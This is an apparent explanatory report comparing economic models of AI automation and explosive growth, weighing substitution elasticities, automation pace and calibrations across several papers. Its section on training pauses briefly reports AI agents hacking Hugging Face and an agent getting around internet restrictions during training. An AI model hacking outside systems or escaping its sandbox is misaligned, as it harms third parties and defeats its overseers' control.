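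*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Yotzov and colleagues' survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers. Official output statistics may miss some of AI's benefit, because in experiments that the paper also cites, people asked for far more money to give up chatbots than AI companies earn from them.

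AI can already do more than firms use it for, but how much more depends on the test. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals judged the best model's work to be as good as or better than a human expert's on just under half of them. A month later the Remote Labor Index tested agents on complete freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Newer models presumably do better on both, but the gap between the two results is more lasting evidence of how much harder it is to finish a whole project than one well-described piece of it.

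Programming shows the same gap in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Releasing software also requires people to decide what to build, check it and support it. The gap between activity and releases fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and this other work of 1 if coding makes up about a quarter of the total work, or 0.3 if it makes up half. The finding shows that something besides coding limits output, but it doesn't establish the value of σ.

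AI has made less progress in automating physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, but most repeat movements that engineers have programmed, much as factory robots did decades ago. The tasks these robots do count toward the all-machine share that Jones and Tonetti measure, but hardly any count toward f_Y.

### What the records allow

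These ranges can be put into the explosion condition, using Davidson and colleagues' values for the returns to research. The ranges are rough judgements, and the one for software research is based on the assumption that Anthropic is typical of the field.

| Sector | AI's share of workers' former tasks | Weight | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 25–55% | 1 | 0.25–0.55 |
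| Chip research | 1–10% | 5 | 0.05–0.50 |
| General research | 2–10% | 0.53 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Production | 1–5% | 1 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.32–1.15 |

The top of the range would exceed the threshold of 1 if each f equalled AI's weight, η, but η is lower where AI labour is plentiful. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, almost certainly many more than its human researchers. If each AI task gets ten times as much labour as each human task and σ is 0.5, the highest shares in the table give a total of only 0.17.

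AI companies could estimate η in software research more directly, from AI's share of what they spend on research labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks laboratories to publish what they spend on running AI for research, because there are almost no data on it. It quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing used for running coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% in January, but it could now be 5% or 50%. METR was due to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check, according to Globaia.

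### Training pauses

In 2026 AI companies several times stopped profitable work for safety reasons, whereas growth models generally assume that companies automate a task as soon as doing so is profitable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the company announced a broader pause that also covered running its most capable models with tools. Agents need tools to do research, so such a pause delays the next model and takes AI labour away from current research, which in the theory's terms lowers both C and f_S.

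In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. Anthropic had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, but METR found that it finished training three unreleased models between July and October. So far, the pauses have not stopped Anthropic's overall pace from accelerating.

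Pauses would matter more if the software loop sped up. When a new model takes four months to develop, a two-week pause lengthens the cycle by about an eighth. If development took one month, the same pause would lengthen it by nearly half.

Local opposition to data centres slows the supply of computing. The Economist, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years totalled $85 billion.

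## Simulations of the whole economy: why the projections differ

Published projections range from growth that barely rises above 2% a year by late this century to infinite output six years after a breakthrough in automation. Economists get these figures by writing a model of the whole economy, choosing values for its parameters and calculating what happens year by year. The models have much in common, but in each one something different sets the pace of automation.

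Some forecasts leave out the feedback loops. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points, so the choice of inputs can change the result sevenfold even without feedback.

### Automation as a single jump

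In Davidson and colleagues' timed simulations, AI takes over a chosen fraction of workers' tasks at the start and no more after that. When σ is 1, this initial automation is enough for an explosion. The middle column below shows the explosion condition applied to each case, using their values for the returns to research.

| Tasks AI takes over | Sum in the explosion condition | Years until output is infinite |
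|---|---|---|
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |

This order comes from the note to their figure. The main text of their paper swaps the last two times, but the note's order makes sense because more automation should bring the explosion sooner.

The first case is the fastest even though its sum is lower than the second's. This is probably because better software adds to research effort immediately, while the feedback through production takes effect only after people save and build.

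All three times are measured from the jump, so they are not forecasts of a calendar year. The simulations do not predict when AI will be able to do all of software research, or 15% of everything.

### Automation driven by cost

Jones and Tonetti's model has no such jump. Firms automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, which happens because machines improve and wages rise.

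Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract for $100 and a machine could draft it for $300. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in private business since 1950, and wages rise 2% a year relative to the cost of using a machine, the machine's cost relative to the lawyer's falls by about 5.6% a year. The machine becomes cheaper after about 20 years. If machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in computer manufacturing, and wages rise 4.2% a year relative to the cost of using a machine, this takes about eight years.

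Machines are much worse at some tasks than at others, so automating each new task requires their cost to fall further. Jones and Tonetti choose how steeply difficulty rises from task to task so that the model matches the automated share and capital's share of income between 1950 and 2023. With the value that fits their results, a 1% fall in the cost of machines relative to people eventually lets machines take over about 0.25% of the remaining human tasks. The two rates in the example imply automation rates of 1.4% and 3.5% a year, close to the 1.7% and 4% at which their simulations start.

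The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, so doubling the stock of ideas takes eight times as much research. Davidson and colleagues assume nearly the same return for general research.

Jones and Tonetti call the overall strength of the feedback Φ, and growth explodes when Φ is above 1. In the calibration based on private business, 1% more ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.9%, and 1% more output eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of 1%. Φ is the product of these two effects, which is 0.95. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, 1% more ideas raises output per person by about 6.2%, and Φ is 2.06.

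A Φ of 0.95 is just below that threshold. At that value, growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, and at half that rate if the population grows half as fast. Small changes could push Φ over the threshold. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, the feedback was above it. The March draft lists the steepness of task difficulty as 3.46, but its reported results match 3.93, which it lists for a neighbouring parameter, so the two entries may be swapped. At 3.46, Φ would be about 1.14 and growth would explode.

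### What the two calibrations project

None of this makes much difference for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches about 2.5% a year by 2075 if the historical pattern continues. Their income figures suggest an earlier date. They also report that income per person is 13% above its old trend by 2060, which requires growth to exceed 2% by an average of 0.3 points for forty years. That average fits a growth rate of about 2.5% by 2060. On either date, most people would find the acceleration hard to notice.

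If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must keep doing some essential tasks.

The numbers have changed with each version. In slides from May 2026, Jones presented newer runs, in which the faster case is called "Moore's Law Everywhere". The slides don't give years for the labeled points on the curves, so the May figures below assume the same years as in March, an assumption that fits the growth rates.

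| Version (2026) | History continues: income above trend in 2060 | Computer pace: growth in 2040 | Computer pace: income in 2050, relative to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19% | – | – |
| March | 13% | 9.6% | 7.4 times |
| May | 15% | 13% | 23.5 times |

The case based on history has hardly changed, even though Φ crossed the threshold between January and March. The faster case is much more sensitive. Income in the May runs reaches 23.5 times its trend by 2050, so the explosion probably comes several years earlier than in March. These runs may also use the σ of 0.2 that Bayesian Investor attributes to the paper, which would fit Jones's 19% gain from replacing all cognitive labour.

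Jones and Tonetti run each calibration three times, with different assumptions about the last tasks. In one version machines eventually do every task, in another people always do 3% of them, and in the baseline the share done by people shrinks towards zero. When the historical pattern continues, the three paths look the same for 75 years. They separate only in the distant future, when growth either explodes or falls back to half a per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. At the computer sector's pace, the choice of assumption already matters by the 2050s.

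The dates in the faster case need adjusting because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, and actual growth has been far lower. If growth departs from its past trend in 2026 instead, every date moves about six years later, and income becomes infinite in the mid-2060s. The length of the process, nearly forty years, is a more useful result than the dates.

### Automation driven by computing power

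Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, makes automation depend on computing power. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, but it joins a model of the economy to a model of AI development instead of the climate. Investment buys chips, and better algorithms get more out of them. The resulting computing power for training determines which tasks AI can do, and further computing power runs the trained systems. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips.

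The model's result depends heavily on how much training computing it would take to automate every task, which nobody knows. If effective computing for training grows tenfold a year, full automation would take four years if it required ten thousand times today's amount, and twelve years if it required a trillion times today's amount. Epoch AI published the model as an interactive website partly so that users can try their own values.

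GATE's default σ is about 0.6, so tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back output, but rising computing power keeps automating them. Automation in the model is therefore limited mainly by what AI can do. A model that gave more weight to reorganisation delays, like those in the history of telephone exchanges, would project later automation from the same growth in computing power.

### Automation, machines and wages

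In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and let technology automate more complex ones over time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. The pace of automation is an assumption in their model. AGI arrives after 20 years in one scenario and after five in another. They mainly study wages, which depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital.

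A small example shows how the race works. There is one worker, σ is 0.5, and a machine is as productive as a person at any task it can do.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Number of machines | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 4 | 4.9 | 1.51 |
| 75% | 6 | 6.4 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 6 | 7.0 | 1.00 |

When machines become able to do another quarter of the tasks, output rises by half but the wage falls by about 40%, because the worker's time is concentrated on fewer tasks, where it is less scarce. If the economy then builds two more machines, the output of the automated tasks becomes plentiful, human work becomes scarce again and the wage recovers. Once machines can do everything, the worker earns only what a machine would earn, however many machines there are.

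Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If there are not, wages collapse when automation is complete, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Resources in fixed supply, such as land, can make the fall worse.

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, by contrast, capital's share of income settles at about 37%. Workers receive the other 63%, so wages rise with output even as machines take over nearly all tasks. This result depends on machines remaining practically useless at a few tasks. If 3% of tasks stay human permanently, labour's share eventually approaches 100%, but by then the economy has almost stopped growing.

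### Automation driven by data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) starts from the observation that AI needs examples of the work it is supposed to do. Ordinary production supplies these examples, such as a call centre's transcripts or a law firm's case files. Workers in effect help to train the AI systems that replace them, and as those systems do more of the work, they produce more records to train on.

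When σ is below 1, this process eventually reaches every task. The economy directs resources to tasks whose output is scarce, which generates more data on those tasks and makes machines better at them. But with a fixed amount of capital, the human share of tasks declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If people did 50% of tasks in year 10, for example, they might do 25% in year 20 and 12.5% in year 40. The automation rate would fall from 10% a year to 2.5%. People would keep the remaining work, even where machines could do it, because they would cost less than the computing needed to replace them.

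The early stages of automation can be fast and uneven. Data from one task often helps automate similar tasks, so a group of related tasks can be automated quickly while little of what machines learn from them carries over to the rest of the economy. The present gap between software research and most other work resembles this pattern.

But Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth becomes explosive in finite time when people can reinvest output in more capital, even if tasks are strong complements and extra data helps less and less. Unlike most investments, data doesn't wear out. It improves machines at the tasks they already do and lets them do new ones. In the model, wages rise at first and then stagnate, because the loss of tasks to machines offsets the gain from the machines' higher productivity.

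In this model, a low σ hurts wages in the long run. Economists usually expect the opposite, since a scarce and essential human task should command a high price. Here the scarcity draws production towards that task, and production creates data that leads to the task being automated. The proof gives no dates, so it does not show whether the explosion is decades or centuries away.

### Which assumption matters most

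| Model | σ | What sets the pace of automation | The last tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (simulations) | 1 | One jump of a chosen size | Stay human, but don't limit output | Infinite output 6 to 16 years after the jump |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | 0.3 | Cost of machines relative to people | Never, gradually or fully automated | Growth of about 2.5% by 2075 |
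| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | 0.3 | The same, with faster-improving machines | The same | Growth near 10% by 2040, infinite income by 2060 unless some tasks stay human |
| *GATE* | about 0.6 | Computing power for training AI | Automated once training reaches a set level | Fast or explosive growth, with dates that depend on the settings |
| Korinek and Suh | below 1 | A chosen schedule | Run out, or continue without limit | Wages collapse or keep rising |
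| Farboodi and colleagues | below 1 in the case above | Data from production | Human share shrinks slowly to zero | Explosive growth with stagnant wages, no dates |

The two main positions differ most visibly in the value they give σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI takes over 20% of workers' tasks in every sector, as in Davidson and colleagues' nine-year simulation, but σ is 0.3 instead of 1. Even unlimited AI labour would then produce a one-time gain instead of explosive growth. It would raise each sector's effective labour by at most 38%, and by that much only if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

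If automation continues after the first jump, an explosion is still possible. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for weighing the pace of automation against σ:

Φ ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ total economic growth

If people improve by 0.5% a year and total growth, including population growth, starts at 3%, the formula gives these values for the strength of the feedback.

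| Starting automation rate | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4% a year | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Switching from private business's automation rate to the computer sector's changes the projections more than raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 does. Matching that effect would require a σ of 0.7, and the growth accounting already makes 0.5 look unlikely. Historical data don't limit the future pace of automation in the same way. The assumed pace is therefore the main reason the projections differ, at least if σ is well below 1.

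The two papers also differ in how much research improves machines. When research effort doubles in Davidson and colleagues' model, AI labour eventually doubles six times, once from software and five times from chips. The corresponding figure for machines in Jones and Tonetti's model is about 1.4 doublings in the historical calibration and 3.3 in the faster one. The difference is partly because Jones and Tonetti's machines include tractors and buildings as well as chips, and a single stock of ideas improves all of them.

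The projections are closer than they appear from the headline dates. Davidson and colleagues' slowest simulation takes 16 years from the jump, and Jones and Tonetti's faster calibration takes nearly 40 years from its start. The rest of the apparent gap is the wait for the jump, and Davidson and colleagues don't say when the jump will happen.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasters, points to a similar source of disagreement. It found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they expect different economic effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Those expectations cover both how fast firms would use the AI and how much the remaining human tasks would hold back output, so the survey does not separate the pace of automation from σ.

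### Does a historical calibration assume its answer?

If the model's parameters come from seven decades of steady growth, its projection of slow change is unsurprising. Coey makes a version of this objection. He writes that decades of data are a reasonable baseline, but that the last three to five years have brought important new information about AI, and some parameters the model treats as permanent may change. For example, AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would make new ideas easier to produce.

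He also doubts that a model can represent AI as a single stock of ideas that improves machines by the same percentage at every task. A company that sees one task limiting its production has a strong incentive to direct research at that task. An idea that improves AI may also speed up the next improvement, which a better combine harvester does not do.

Farboodi and colleagues' model gives some support to the point about direction, since data in the model does build up where output is scarce. It also suggests a limit, because firms ignore the value their data will have for everyone else and so put less capital into the neglected tasks than would be best for the whole economy.

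Another of Coey's suggestions could matter even more. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, but many people use AI as a partner. If AI helped people get better at the bottleneck tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, the approximate formula would give a Φ of about 1.5 at the historical automation rate. Growth would then explode even if machines took over tasks no faster at the start.

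Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects its timetable. The post predicts that robots able to do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. It interprets the slower calibration as putting them in the 2040s or later, and says this difference explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. The post attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to a low σ, but its own argument depends on faster automation. Once machines do all the essential human tasks, a low σ no longer makes growth depend on people.

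The post's evidence for its timetable is weaker than its logic. It extends METR's time horizons, which come mostly from programming and other computer work, to physical tasks. It cites promising research on robot dexterity and treats the remaining problems as ordinary hardware engineering, but such engineering can take a long time, as the forty years of improvements to tractors show. The post itself predicts new weak links after 2030, such as energy supply. Conversable Economist also points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Most of the simulations focus much less on these limits than on the limits to human labour.

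Coey criticised the January draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper for assuming its answer. Their second calibration responds to that charge. By the end of March, one of their two main cases had the whole economy automating at the pace of the computer sector, which they describe as a break with the past. They consider the two cases extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. Even with feedback twice as strong as an explosion requires, the process takes about forty years, because the remaining weak links hold back output until machines take them over.

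The reply answers part of the objection by showing that a pace well above the national average can still mean decades of transition. The slower case was also always conditional, since it was described as a continuation of historical patterns. But the faster case is also based on historical patterns. In it, the work that machines can do per person grows by about 14% a year at first. AI labour, at its recent tenfold yearly growth, grows by that much in about three weeks. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AI is still a small part of all machinery, but the computer sector is hardly an upper limit on what AI could do.

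A shortcut in the March draft can be used to estimate how much faster automation would have to be for the explosion to arrive within years rather than decades. The time left before the explosion is roughly 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × the starting growth rate). For the computer calibration this gives 23 years, compared with nearly 40 in the full simulation. If machines instead took over 8% of the remaining tasks in the first year, Φ would be about 4 and growth might start near 10%. The shortcut then gives a little over three years, or perhaps six if the full simulation again took proportionally longer. Automating the whole economy at twice the computer sector's rate would thus bring the result close to Davidson and colleagues' fastest simulation, even with σ at 0.3.
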